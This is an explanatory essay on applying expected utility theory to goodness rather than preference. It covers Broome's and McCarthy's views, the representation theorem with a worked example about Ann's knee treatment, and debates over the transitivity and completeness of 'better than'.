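# Expected utility theory applied to goodness instead of preference

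## What does it mean for a utility function to represent goodness?

Expected utility theory is a mathematical theory for ranking options whose results are uncertain. It starts with a relation that compares options two at a time and assumes that this relation obeys a few rules, called axioms. The axioms imply that each possible result can be given a number, its utility, so that one option ranks above another exactly when its probability-weighted average utility is higher. Economists usually take the relation to be a person's preference. The philosopher John Broome uses "is at least as good as" instead, and several later writers follow him. The utilities then represent how good the possible results are, regardless of what anyone wants.

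Broome (1999) points out in *Ethics out of Economics* that expected utility theory is formally only a set of axioms and theorems, so any relation that satisfies the axioms can take the place of preference. He proposes two candidates, "is better than" and "is better for the person than".

The idea grew out of a theorem about preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published their axioms for rational preference in 1944 (Frank Ramsey had an earlier version, which got little attention). In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi used axioms of this kind to prove that, under conditions that look mild, a society's preferences have a utility function that is the sum of its members' utility functions. Broome (1987), in *Utilitarianism and expected utility*, reinterpreted this as a theorem about general good and the good of individuals, and Broome (1991), in *Weighing Goods*, built a full account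 of the structure of good on that reinterpretation. He thought this approach more general because it applies whether or not a person's preferences determine her good. He uses "utility" only for the representing function. The word ordinarily means usefulness, as Broome (1991) recalls in *Utility*, and the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham narrowed it to a tendency to produce benefit or happiness. Economists later used it both for a person's good and for the number that represents her preferences. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, argues that this double use led to a substantive mistake, because it let economists assume without argument that the number measures the good. He recommends calling a person's good "wellbeing", or simply "good".

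### Outcomes, prospects and betterness

An outcome is a way things may turn out, described fully enough to include everything that matters to its value. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, uses states of affairs specific enough to settle everything that bears on anyone's wellbeing. McCarthy, in *Probability in Ethics*, uses whole histories of the world, past, present and future. A description that omits something that matters can cover two outcomes of different value, and no single number can be right for both. For example, "she gets home at six" is incomplete if it matters whether she has missed her daughter's birthday party.

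A prospect is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability, where the probabilities add up to one. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give the example of someone who thinks sun and rain equally likely. Taking an umbrella to work gives her the prospect of staying dry for certain, while leaving it at home gives her an even chance of staying dry or getting wet. As the first option shows, an outcome is itself a prospect in which that outcome has probability one. Any ranking of prospects therefore includes a ranking of outcomes.

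(There is a second way to set this up. Rabinowicz (2001), in *Prioritarianism and Uncertainty*, takes a prospect to be an assignment of outcomes to "states of nature" such as rain and sun. Given suitable axioms, the ranking of prospects then determines the probabilities of the states as well as the utilities. The simpler version, with the probabilities given in advance, is enough to explain representation.)

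The betterness relation holds between two prospects when the one is at least as good as the other. The other comparisons come from it by definition:

- A is better than B when A is at least as good as B and B is not at least as good as A.
- A and B are equally good when each is at least as good as the other.

People judge what is better every day. They call sunny weather better than wet weather, or ask whether a change of job would be an improvement. Both examples come from Broome (1999), *Goodness is reducible to betterness*.

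General betterness is betterness overall, from no particular person's point of view. Individual betterness is betterness for one particular person. A new job in another city may be better for Ann and worse for her husband, which leaves open whether her taking it is better overall. Each person has her own individual betterness relation, but there is only one general relation for the whole society. "Better for" has a wide sense here. Broome counts anything that is worth a person's having, including mere fun, which people often wouldn't call good for them in everyday speech. The definition also leaves open what makes a life go well. Some philosophers think it is the quality of a person's experiences, others the satisfaction of her desires, and others the possession of things like knowledge and close relationships. McCarthy wants his discussion to accommodate all of these views, and the formal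 framework is compatible with each of them.

The better of two prospects can turn out worse. McCarthy illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor is treating a patient with a minor complaint. Drug A would partly cure it. Of drugs B and C, one would cure the patient completely and the other would kill him, and the doctor cannot tell which is which. If B happens to be the cure, giving B would have the best result, but drug A still offers the better prospect on any view that takes probabilities into account. Some philosophers deny this and judge a prospect by what would in fact happen. McCarthy replies that such a view gives poor guidance to someone in the doctor's position. Expected utility theory takes probabilities into account, as McCarthy's view does. On this approach, a claim that one uncertain prospect is better than another always presupposes some probabilities,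 and someone who rejects those probabilities may reject the claim.

### The axioms as claims about "better than"

The notation L ≽ M means that prospect L is at least as good as prospect M, and pL + (1 − p)N denotes the mixture that yields L with probability p and N otherwise. The axioms in the style of von Neumann and Morgenstern are as follows, for all prospects L, M and N.

- *Transitivity.* If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N. Example: if sun is better for the wedding than cloud, and cloud is better than rain, then sun is better than rain.
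- *Completeness.* Either L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both. Example: moving to the new job is better than staying in the old one, or worse, or exactly as good.
- *Independence.* For every p above 0 and below 1, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N. Example: if a walk is better than a film, then "a walk on heads, the dentist on tails" is better than "a film on heads, the dentist on tails".
- *Continuity.* If L is better than M and M is better than N, then some mixture of L and N is better than M, and some other mixture of L and N is worse than M. Example: if arriving early is better than arriving on time, and arriving on time is better than arriving late, then a route that is almost sure to be early, with a tiny risk of being late, is better than one that is sure to be on time, and a route that is almost sure to be late is worse.

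Presentations differ in detail. McCarthy combines transitivity and completeness into a single axiom, "ordering". Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note a further assumption about mixtures of mixtures, which means in effect that only the final probabilities of the outcomes matter. For example, a coin toss that leads to a second coin toss is as good as a single draw with the same overall chances.

None of these claims involves choice, desire or rationality, and each could be false. Neither the transitivity of "better than" nor the transitivity of rational preference implies the other without a premise connecting them. In the chapter *The Coherence of Good*, Broome (1991) argued that general and individual betterness conform to the axioms. A few years later he wrote, more cautiously, that each betterness relation satisfies them "fairly well, though not perfectly". The theorem that follows assumes the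 axioms.

### The representation theorem

Suppose a betterness relation satisfies all the axioms. Then there is a function u, which gives a number u(x) to each outcome x, such that for any two prospects

L ≽ M if and only if p₁u(x₁) + … + pₘu(xₘ) ≥ q₁u(y₁) + … + qₙu(yₙ),

where L gives the outcomes x₁, …, xₘ the probabilities p₁, …, pₘ, and M gives the outcomes y₁, …, yₙ the probabilities q₁, …, qₙ. In words: one prospect is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility, the average of the utilities of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is at least as great.

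Greaves distinguishes two senses of "represent". A function on prospects *represents* a betterness relation if it gives higher numbers to better prospects and equal numbers to equally good ones. This is a weak condition, since any other function that keeps the same order also meets it. A function on outcomes *expectationally represents* the relation if its probability-weighted averages put all the prospects in the right order. This condition is much stronger, and the theorem guarantees that, under its axioms, some function meets it.

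The second half of the theorem is about uniqueness. Another function v represents goodness in the same way as u if and only if v = au + b, for some positive number a and number b. Mathematicians call v a positive affine transformation of u. McCarthy compares the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which measure temperature in essentially the same way with different zeros and units. A temperature in Fahrenheit is 1.8 times the temperature in Celsius, plus 32. A rise from 10 to 30 degrees Celsius is twice a rise from 10 to 20, and this is still true in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 36 and 18 degrees. But it makes no sense to call 20 degrees Celsius twice as hot as 10, because in Fahrenheit those temperatures are 68 and 50.

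A utility function of this kind is cardinal only in the sense that ratios of differences between utilities are meaningful, while the zero and the unit are arbitrary. An outcome with a utility of 0 is therefore not necessarily neutral, and one with a negative utility is not necessarily bad.

### A worked example

Ann has injured her knee, and treatment could lead to one of three outcomes: a full recovery, a stiff knee, or lasting pain. The outcomes are alike in every other respect that matters. A full recovery would be best for Ann, and lasting pain would be worst. Physiotherapy is certain to leave her with a stiff knee. Surgery will lead to either a full recovery or lasting pain, with chances that depend on the surgeon.

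Surgery would be better for her than physiotherapy if it were almost sure to succeed, and worse if it were almost sure to fail. Given the axioms, the two treatments are equally good for her at exactly one chance of success. Suppose it is 70%. If full recovery has a utility of 1 and lasting pain has a utility of 0, the expected utility of surgery at that chance is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Since the stiff knee is as good for her as that prospect, its utility must also be 0.7.

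The same method covers any outcome between the best and the worst. Suppose occasional pain is exactly as good for Ann as a 20% chance of full recovery and an 80% chance of lasting pain, so its utility is 0.2. Suppose also that an injection has an even chance of leaving her with a stiff knee or with occasional pain. Independence lets us replace each outcome with an equally good prospect, so we can replace the stiff knee with a 70% chance of full recovery and the occasional pain with a 20% chance. The injection is then as good as a prospect whose overall chance of full recovery is half of 70% plus half of 20%, which is 45%. Its utility is therefore 0.45, the average of 0.7 and 0.2. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk stress that the averaging comes simply from repeatedly substituting equally good prospects and simplifying the probabilities.

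Utilities can also be above 1 or below 0. Suppose a treatment could leave Ann's knee stronger than it was before the injury. If a full recovery is as good for her as an 80% chance of the stronger knee and a 20% chance of lasting pain, then 1 = 0.8 × u(stronger knee), so the stronger knee has a utility of 1.25. If lasting pain is as good for her as a 20% chance of full recovery and an 80% chance of losing the leg, then 0 = 0.2 + 0.8 × u(losing the leg), so losing the leg has a utility of −0.25.

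The example also shows why only some changes of scale are harmless. The table gives the expected values of u, 10u + 5, and the square of u for each prospect.

| Prospect for Ann | u | 10u + 5 | u² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recovery for certain | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| Stiff knee for certain | 0.7 | 12 | 0.49 |
| 70% chance of full recovery, otherwise lasting pain | 0.7 | 12 | 0.7 |
| 60% chance of full recovery, otherwise lasting pain | 0.6 | 11 | 0.6 |
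| Lasting pain for certain | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Every comparison in the column for 10u + 5 comes out the same as it did for u. This would be true of any prospects. The probabilities in a prospect add up to one, so the expected value of 10u + 5 is always ten times the expected value of u, plus five. A prospect with a higher expected u therefore also has a higher expected 10u + 5.

Squaring also keeps the three original outcomes in order, since 1 is greater than 0.49 and 0.49 is greater than 0, but it can misorder prospects. The stiff knee drops to 0.49, below the 0.6 of surgery with a 60% chance of success, so ranking the treatments by their expected squares would put that surgery above physiotherapy. But the axioms show that physiotherapy is better for Ann. Surgery with a 70% chance of success and surgery with a 60% chance share a 60% chance of full recovery and a 30% chance of lasting pain. In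 the remaining tenth of cases, the first gives her a full recovery and the second gives her lasting pain, so by independence the first is better. The stiff knee is exactly as good as the first, so by transitivity it is better than the second.

The example also shows why only affine transformations work. The end points can have any two numbers, provided the full recovery gets the higher one. If the numbers are 15 and 5, the stiff knee must get 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 = 12, because it is as good as the 70% prospect and an expectational function must give the two the same value. The numbers for the end points determine all the others, and choosing them amounts to choosing a zero and a unit.

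Every permitted change of scale preserves the ratios between differences in utility, and these ratios correspond to odds. The difference in utility between a full recovery and a stiff knee is 0.3, and the difference between a stiff knee and lasting pain is 0.7. On the scale 10u + 5, the differences are 3 and 7, so their ratio is the same. Surgery and physiotherapy are equally good for Ann when the ratio of surgery's chance of failure to its chance of success is also 3 to 7. If the utilities are squared, the differences are 0.51 and 0.49, and their ratio doesn't match these odds.

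Even so, we do not have to use an expectational function. Broome quotes an observation that the economist Kenneth Arrow made about preferences in 1951, which also applies to betterness. We can keep the squared scale if we rank prospects by the expected value of the *square root* of the numbers instead. The stiff knee then scores √0.49 = 0.7 and the doubtful surgery scores 0.6, which is the right order again. An expectational function is convenient because it lets us use the simple rule of averaging, but this does not by itself show that equal steps in utility are equal amounts of goodness.

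### From betterness to numbers

When a utility function represents goodness, the facts about which prospects are better than which come first, and the function summarises them. Applications often look as though they work the other way, with outcomes that already have utilities and averages that make some prospects better than others. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, observes the same contrast in the case of preference. Naive uses of decision theory start with probabilities and utilities and calculate which act to choose, whereas the usual justifications of the theory start with preferences among acts and derive the probabilities and utilities from them.

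McCarthy argues against a claim he finds in Derek Parfit and Samuel Scheffler, among others, that once we know which outcomes are better than which, we need only add that the better prospect is the one with the greater expected goodness. If outcome x is better than y, and y is better than z, a function that assigns them 1, 0.9 and 0 gets their order right, and so does one that assigns them 1, 0.1 and 0. An even chance of x or z has an expected value of 0.5 on either function, so y for certain is better than the gamble by the first function and worse by the second. The order of the outcomes therefore leaves this comparison open, as it does almost every comparison between prospects. One could settle it by giving y the value 0.5, because y is in the middle, but that would be arbitrary.

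The representation theorem does not fill the gap either. It guarantees only that if the full ranking of prospects obeys the axioms, some function represents it. The axioms are consistent with y being better than the gamble, worse than it, or equally good, so we cannot use the theorem to find out which.

There are also betterness relations that no function represents, which is one of Broome's reasons for treating betterness as more fundamental than value. His example is the "leximin" ranking of distributions of wellbeing. It compares two distributions by how well off the worst-off person is in each. If there is a tie, it compares the second worst-off person in each, and so on up. Leximin ranks any two distributions among the same number of people, yet there is no way to give each distribution a number so that the better one always gets the higher number.

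The 70% figure in Ann's case depends on what a stiff knee and lasting pain would each do to her life, and a doctor or Ann herself could be mistaken about it. The axioms are equally consistent with 20% or 95%. If she turns out to be a dancer, a stiff knee may be much worse for her than her doctor assumed, even if he was right about full recovery and lasting pain. Surgery would then be worth having at a lower chance of success, perhaps 50%, in which case the utility of the stiff knee on the same scale would be 0.5.

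## Why start from what is better and not from what people prefer?

Suppose Ann is a dancer who thinks a stiff knee would hardly matter, because nobody has told her she couldn't dance on one. Her preferences may obey every axiom and still give the stiff knee a utility of 0.9, where full recovery is 1 and lasting pain is 0. If surgery has a 70% chance of full recovery and otherwise leaves lasting pain, while physiotherapy is certain to leave her knee stiff, she prefers physiotherapy, because 0.9 is more than 0.7. But if the stiff knee's value on the scale of her good is 0.5, surgery is better for her. The same theorem yields both functions, even though they rank the treatments differently.

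We would need a further premise to infer what is better for Ann from what she prefers. In *Modern utilitarianism*, Broome calls this premise "preferencism", the view that, of any two states of affairs, the one a person prefers is always better for her. He finds that few people defend this simple version, since people often form preferences hastily, imprudently or on false information. Most preferencists appeal instead to the preferences a person would have if she were rational and well informed. If Ann were well informed, she would know about the dancing and would prefer surgery.

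The word "satisfaction" can make preferencism look more obvious than it is. Satisfying someone's preference only means bringing about what she prefers, whether or not she feels anything. In Broome's example, a parent prefers that her children prosper after she is dead. If they do, her preference is satisfied even though she feels no satisfaction.

On some views of rationality, even a fully informed person can rationally prefer what is worse. McCarthy cites David Hume's claim that it is not irrational to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. If Hume is right, a preference can be rational even when the thing preferred is worse for everyone, including the person who prefers it.

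Starting from betterness is compatible with preferencism. A preferencist can translate "surgery is better for Ann" into "Ann would prefer surgery if she were rational and well informed", and the axioms for individual betterness then become axioms for those preferences. Someone who thinks wellbeing consists in something else can use the same theory without the translation. Some economists suspect this approach of paternalism, but Broome replies that simply speaking of a person's good is not paternalistic. Surgery can be better for Ann while the decision remains hers.

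General betterness is harder to translate into preferences, because no single person's preferences could replace it. Economists say that one thing is "socially preferred" to another, though Broome notes that they often mean simply that it is better. To actually define general betterness by preferences, they would have to combine many people's preferences, which give no obvious way to compare one person's gain with another's loss. Many economists therefore kept only a unanimity rule, under which one state is better than another if someone prefers it and nobody prefers the other. Broome calls the result "fairly useless", since that condition rarely holds.

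### Why should goodness obey the axioms?

Decision theorists defended the axioms as requirements of rationality. Only an agent can be rational or irrational, so it is not obvious why the axioms should apply to goodness.

In *The Coherence of Good*, Broome explored what he considered the most straightforward argument that betterness obeys the axioms. The first step is to show that rational preferences obey them, and the second is to identify each betterness relation with some rational preference relation. He concluded that this could not completely succeed. The second step might fail because Ann's own preferences will not match her individual betterness relation if she cares about her daughter as well as herself. We could instead imagine a guardian who cares only about Ann's good and, for general betterness, an impartial observer who always prefers the better of two prospects. But if betterness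 violated the axioms, the observer's preferences would too, and a decision theorist would have to call her irrational. The argument therefore needs the premise that a rational person can always prefer the better to the worse. This is plausible, but anyone who thinks betterness violates an axiom has a reason to deny it.

McCarthy thinks we nearly always have no need to go through preferences. If there is a good argument that rational preferences have a certain structure, we can usually restate it as an argument about betterness, which commits us to less. Independence is his example. In the earlier coin toss, both plans lead to the dentist on tails, but on heads one leads to the walk and the other to the film. Neither plan is better on tails, and the plan with the walk is better on heads, so it is the better prospect. This argument uses no premise about preference or rationality, but it does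 assume that the value of what happens on tails is independent of what would have happened on heads, which critics of the axiom deny.

The best-known argument for transitivity, the money pump, is less convincing when restated in terms of betterness. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and starts with A. She will pay a penny to exchange A for C, another to exchange C for B, and a third to exchange B for A. She then has A again but is three pence poorer. This gives her a reason to avoid such preferences, but betterness is a relation between alternatives, not an agent who can lose money by trading.

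We can take the agent out of the money-pump argument. Suppose that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A, and that a few pence make too little difference to reverse any of these comparisons. Then C less a penny is better than A, B less two pence is better than C less a penny, and A less three pence is better than B less two pence. Every step is an improvement, yet A less three pence is worse than A. This is a contradiction only if a series of improvements must end in something better, which is just what transitivity asserts. An agent who always moved to the better alternative would end up worse off, but to infer from this that betterness has no cycles, we would again have to assume that preferring the better is never irrational.

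Broome also defends the transitivity of betterness by appeal to the logic of comparatives. If one thing is wetter than a second, and the second is wetter than a third, the first must be wetter than the third. He thinks the same is true of every comparative, including "better than". Someone who believes in a cycle of betterness could answer that it compares things in different respects, as when A is kinder than B and B is cheaper than C. Broome could reply that these are not comparisons of overall goodness, so the cycle is not a cycle of "better than".

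For completeness, the move from preference to betterness removes a difficulty. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, points out that the representation theorems require a complete ranking of infinitely many prospects. Each preference takes up some of a person's finite mental resources, so no human being could have infinitely many, and he doubts that rationality can require the impossible. Betterness has no such limit. One prospect can be better than another even if nobody has ever thought of either. (It may still be that some goods are too different to rank, which is a problem for betterness as much as for preference.)

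### Wedgwood's argument from goodness to preference

Wedgwood's main argument goes in the opposite direction from the one Broome explored. He asks what "preference" would have to mean for rational preferences to obey the axioms, and considers three ordinary or philosophical senses of the word.

- *Liking.* A rational person can have mixed feelings. She may like a man's company because he is witty and dislike it because he is callous, so her likings need not form a consistent ranking.
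- *Choosing.* Which of two options a rational person is prepared to choose can depend on what else is available. Someone torn between the army and the church may consider both eligible. If a slightly better-paid army career becomes available, she may rule out the original army career but not the church.
- *Judging better.* Suppose someone is 51% confident that A is slightly better than B, and 49% confident that B is enormously better than A. She thinks A is probably better, but it would be rational for her to choose B.

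Wedgwood argues that the axioms of coherence hold if preferring A to B means having a higher expectation of A's goodness than of B's. This expectation is an average across the hypotheses about how good an option is, weighted by one's confidence in each. A ranking by such averages is automatically transitive. But then the expectation of goodness explains the choice, and the preference adds nothing to the explanation. He concludes that a rational choice maximises expected goodness.

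If Wedgwood is right, we cannot support the axioms for goodness by first establishing them for preference, because preferences obey them only when they follow expected goodness. His conclusion doesn't independently support the axioms either, because it assumes that goodness already comes in degrees that we can average, whereas Broome starts with a ranking and gets the numbers from the theorem. Wedgwood also accepts that a rational person may be cautious about any ordinary good. She may take 100 units for certain over an even chance of 0 or 201, even though the gamble averages 100.5. He therefore restricts his claim to a special kind of goodness, "choiceworthiness", which we have to define by its role in rational choice. An option's choiceworthiness can depend on what else is available, as in the case of the army and the church. A betterness relation compares two prospects regardless of what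 else is available, so a theory of choiceworthiness would not by itself establish that betterness obeys the axioms.

### Whose probabilities?

One prospect can be better than another before anyone knows the outcome, because betterness at that stage depends on how good the possible outcomes are and how probable each is. Suppose again that surgery is as good for Ann as physiotherapy when its chance of success is 70%. Ann puts the chance at 90% because a friend recovered well. The hospital's records support 60%. Unknown to everyone, an infection has reduced the objective chance to 20%.

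The ranking of prospects is the same in each case. A 90% chance of full recovery is better than a stiff knee, and a 60% or 20% chance is worse. The open question is which of these prospects surgery gives Ann. Surgery is better than physiotherapy relative to her own probabilities but worse relative to the records.

McCarthy finds problems with both a person's own probabilities and objective chances. On the account that Ramsey and the statistician Leonard Savage developed, a person's probabilities need only fit together with suitably structured preferences. Someone who is nearly certain that the world will end this afternoon can meet that condition. Objective chances seem to have more authority, but there may be too few of them. A radium atom plausibly has an objective chance of decaying in the next hour. It is less clear that a run on a particular bank next year has an objective chance, and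 if it does, we may be unable to discover it.

Probabilities that fit the available evidence seem best suited to a decision like Ann's. They exclude her unfounded 90%, and someone can actually consult the records. But evidence is always some person's evidence at some time, and the surgeon may know things that Ann does not. "Surgery is the better prospect" is therefore incomplete until we say whose evidence we mean. McCarthy thinks the choice of probabilities is itself partly ethical. Someone who sees ethics as a joint effort to bring about good outcomes may favour objective chances, while someone who sees it as a fair compromise between people may want to respect each person's beliefs, even irrational ones. (When people's probabilities differ, respecting all of them creates further problems.)

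One could avoid the choice by judging prospects by what would actually happen, a view McCarthy rejects in discussing Jackson's case of the three drugs. He considers an argument for it, adapted from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. A pharmacist who knows that drug B is the cure tells the doctor, "You ought to use drug B." She seems to be right, even though the doctor's evidence favoured drug A, the partial cure. McCarthy replies that her remark gives the doctor new evidence, which makes B the better prospect given what he now knows. He adds that there may often be no fact about what would have happened. If Ann never has the surgery, it may be neither true that it would have succeeded nor that it would have failed. In that case the view doesn't settle which treatment was better.

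### Is anything simply better?

Some philosophers deny that anything is better without being better in some particular way. Peter Geach compared "good" with "big". A big flea is not a big animal, and nothing is big without being a big something. He thought that, likewise, there are good knives and good doctors, but nothing is just good, and that a word like "event" has too little content to set a standard for good events. Philippa Foot doubted that moral philosophers could make sense of a "best state of affairs" that everyone ought to promote. Thomson argued that whatever is good is good in some way, such as good for someone or good at something.

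Thomson's objection applies to general betterness but not to individual betterness, since "better for Ann" names one of the ways of being better that she allows. Broome denies that he is talking about anything metaphysically mysterious, and calls his subject the "homely matter" of which things are better or worse than others. In *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, he also argues that ethics needs no absolute property of goodness beyond these comparisons. For example, "It is a good thing you remembered the corkscrew" means that it would have been worse if you had forgotten it. Width, by contrast, has an absolute zero, so saying that an electron has no width means more than that nothing is narrower. Broome finds no similar zero of goodness that ethics requires.

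This is a good reply to the charge of mystery, but Geach could accept most of the examples. He could say that sun is better weather for a picnic, and that remembering the corkscrew was better for the people who wanted wine. Broome's example of people debating how best to cope with the sufferings of refugees is harder to treat this way. Most policies will be better for some people and worse for others, and saying whom each is better for does not settle which is better overall. A sceptic can say that people who ask this are really asking which policy is more just, or which a benevolent person would choose. McCarthy calls talk of betterness a harmless organising tool, and it could still organise answers to these questions. We would then have to defend the axioms as claims about justice or benevolence.

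### Can a betterness ordering express duties?

Many people think breaking a promise is wrong in itself, apart from any harm it causes. Broome shows that a betterness ordering can take this into account. If Ann breaks a promise, one consequence is that she has broken a promise, and we can count this as a bad feature of the outcome.

But this does not capture the thought that Ann has a special responsibility for her own promises. Suppose that, all else equal, she could stop two strangers from breaking their promises by breaking one of hers. If each broken promise is equally bad, the outcome with only one is better from an impartial point of view, so general betterness favours breaking her promise. The same problem arises for the view that one should not kill an innocent person even to prevent five other killings.

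Some philosophers respond by giving each agent her own ordering. Relative to Ann, her breaking a promise is worse than two strangers' breaking theirs, but the order may be different relative to each stranger. Each ordering can obey the axioms and have its own utility function. If Ann should not break a promise today even to stop herself from breaking two tomorrow, we can let the ordering also depend on the time. But "better relative to Ann" does not mean "better for Ann", because keeping the promise might ruin her. Philosophers disagree about whether the first phrase describes a kind of goodness or only restates what Ann ought to do.

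Even an ordering of this kind may not accommodate an absolute duty. Suppose any chance of killing an innocent person, however small, makes a prospect worse than an ordinary safe outcome, whatever good it might also bring. Then no mixture of a wonderful outcome and a killing is better than the safe outcome. This violates continuity, so no expectational utility function represents the ordering.

Someone who defends such duties can leave them out of the ordering. Broome notes that most theories that recognise moral considerations besides good still give good some role. On such a theory, it would be better if Ann broke her promise and the strangers kept theirs, but she still ought to keep hers.

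## Can any two things be ranked as better, worse or equally good?

If betterness is transitive and complete, it puts all prospects in a single order, with ties allowed. Philosophers have offered counterexamples to both axioms. If transitivity fails, so that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A, no function can represent the relation, because A's number would have to be higher than itself. But much of expected utility theory still holds if only completeness fails, leaving some pairs unranked.

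### Can "better than" go in a circle?

Broome's claim that every comparative is transitive fits the way people use comparatives. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023) observe in *The case for comparability* that it sounds contradictory to say that the soup is better than the salad and the salad is better than the dessert, but the soup is not better than the dessert. They borrow another example from the philosopher Samuel Wheeler. If someone invents the word "glof" and tells us that John is glofer than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred, we know that John is glofer than Fred without knowing what "glof" means. The inference seems to depend on the comparative form rather than on anything special about goodness.

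Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin nevertheless argue that betterness can go in a circle. Their "spectrum arguments" use experiences that vary in both intensity and duration. Let A be a year of agony. B is slightly less intense but lasts much longer, and seems worse than A. C is slightly milder than B but lasts much longer still, and seems worse than B. After enough steps we reach Z, a very mild headache that lasts for an immense time. If each pain is worse than the one before, transitivity implies that Z is worse than A. Yet many people think no amount of mild headache could be as bad as a year of agony.

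Rachels and Temkin accept every step, accept that Z is better than A, and reject transitivity. Someone who keeps transitivity must either accept that Z is worse than A or reject at least one step. Rejecting a step is easier than it looks. Suppose, for illustration, that the badness of a pain of intensity *i* lasting *t* years is *i* × *t*/(1 + *t*). On this formula, making a pain longer always makes it worse, but its badness never reaches *i*.

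| Pain | Intensity | Years | Badness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 50 |
| B | 90 | 2 | 60 |
| C | 80 | 4 | 64 |
| D | 70 | 20 | 66.7 |
| E | 60 | any number | below 60 |

B, C and D are each worse than the pain before, but no pain of intensity 60 is worse than D, however long it lasts. Smaller drops in intensity would make the series longer, but it would still never reach the headache. Every pain after A would have to be worse than A, so its badness, and therefore its intensity, would have to stay above 50. The formula also implies that for any pain, some slightly milder pain would be worse if it lasted long enough. So we can accept something very close to the thought behind each step and still hold that Z is better than A, without creating a cycle.

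Rachels and Temkin could answer that it is hard to believe in a particular drop in intensity that no extra duration can make up for. A common reply is that the location of this drop is vague. No single hair makes the difference between being bald and not being bald in any way we can identify, and the same may be true of the step at which the series stops getting worse. (Not everyone accepts this diagnosis.)

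In *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, Nebel (2018) constructs spectrum arguments from combinations of good and bad experiences. He argues that, given these arguments, opponents of transitivity must either say that something good is worse than something that isn't good or give up the notion of the good altogether. He thinks something good can't be worse than something that isn't good, and concludes that we must reject the spectrum arguments.

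Temkin also suggests that transitivity could fail because value may be "essentially comparative", so that how good a meal is depends partly on which other meals were available. A might then have one value in comparison with B and another in comparison with C. Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, rejects the inference from comparative value to intransitivity. One reply to that inference is that an outcome's description must include everything that matters to its value. If the alternatives matter, soup when there was steak and soup when there was only bread are different outcomes. An apparent cycle among three meals then involves more than three outcomes, so it need not be a cycle.

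Muñoz (2022) argues in *Sources of transitivity* that constant values would not guarantee transitivity either, because values may have several dimensions that combine non-additively. Majority rule is a simple example. Suppose the order from brightest to dimmest is Jupiter, Mars, Venus on one night, Mars, Venus, Jupiter on the next, and Venus, Jupiter, Mars on the third. Then on most nights Jupiter is brighter than Mars, Mars is brighter than Venus, and Venus is brighter than Jupiter. "Better in most respects" forms the same cycle if three things are ranked in these orders in three respects in which they can be good.

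Dorr and colleagues, using the planets as an example, reply that "brighter on most nights" counts nights and is not a genuine comparative of "bright". Broome can say the same of "better in most respects". Temkin could insist that overall betterness does work like this, and Dorr and colleagues agree that his view is a substantive one about value, but they find the evidence for transitivity far more compelling than the cases against it. Their judgment seems reasonable, since one can accommodate most of what makes the spectrum arguments attractive without accepting a cycle.

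### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers have been readier to give up completeness. Suppose Ben could become a clarinettist or a lawyer. The philosopher Ruth Chang, adapting an example from Joseph Raz, invites us to make three judgments about such a case:

- Neither career is better than the other.
- The clarinet career would be better if it paid ten dollars more.
- Even with the extra ten dollars, the clarinet career is not better than the legal one.

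If the original careers were equally good, anything better than the clarinet career would also be better than the legal one. The improved clarinet career is better than the original clarinet career but not better than the legal one, so the original careers are not equally good. Since neither is better, they are unranked, meaning neither is at least as good as the other. Ronald de Sousa used this kind of argument in 1974 against the completeness of preference.

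Unlike being equally good, being unranked isn't transitive. The legal career is unranked against both clarinet careers, although one clarinet career is better than the other.

### Incommensurable, on a par, or vague?

Raz called such careers incommensurable. In his view, they offer different kinds of good, and no fact about their overall value makes one better or makes them equal. Chang thinks they are "on a par", which she takes to be a fourth way for two things to compare, alongside better, worse and equally good. Ben's careers would then be comparable, but neither would be at least as good as the other, so the completeness axiom would still be false.

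Rabinowicz allows for such cases by analysing value in terms of preference. On his account, one thing is better than another if we are required to prefer it, and the two are equally good if we are required to be indifferent. If Ben may prefer either career, neither condition holds. Dorr and colleagues object that a person might be required to prefer x to y or be indifferent between them, without being required to do either one in particular. On Rabinowicz's account, x would then be at least as good as y, and y would not be at least as good as x, yet x would not be better, which contradicts the definition of "better".

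Broome argued in 1997 that comparisons like the one between a legal career and a clarinet career are vague. In a series of clarinet careers that differ only in salary, the worst paid is clearly worse than the legal career and the best paid is clearly better. If there were a range of salaries in between for which it was definitely true that neither career is better, the upper edge of that range would presumably be blurred. A clarinet career at that edge would definitely be no worse than the legal one, but it would be unsettled whether it was better.

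Broome's "collapsing principle" rules out a zone of definite incomparability with vague edges. Under this principle, if y is not better than x, and it is not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. The rationale is that x has an advantage that y lacks. At a vague edge, where the legal career is not better and it is unsettled whether the clarinet career is, the principle implies that the clarinet career is better, so the question is settled. A zone of definite incomparability would therefore need perfectly sharp edges, which is hard to believe of a relation as vague as "better than". If the whole zone is vague, the principle does not apply, because for every career in the zone we can't definitely deny that the clarinet career is better, and we can't definitely deny that the legal career is better.

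Dorr and colleagues give a counterexample to the principle. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a statue, and it is currently unsettled whether the crown is part of the statue. The original bronze is not heavier than the statue, and it is not definitely false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze, so the principle implies that the statue is heavier. The statue is also not heavier than the original bronze and the crown together, and it is not definitely false that the two together are heavier than the statue, so the principle implies that they are heavier. The statue would then have to include some of the crown but not all of it, which is absurd.

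### The case for comparability

Dorr and colleagues still agree with Broome that these comparisons are vague and that completeness holds. They defend it for comparatives in general. If we can assess two things for a quality at all, one of them has it at least as much as the other. (The condition excludes questions like whether the Eiffel Tower is taller than the square root of two.)

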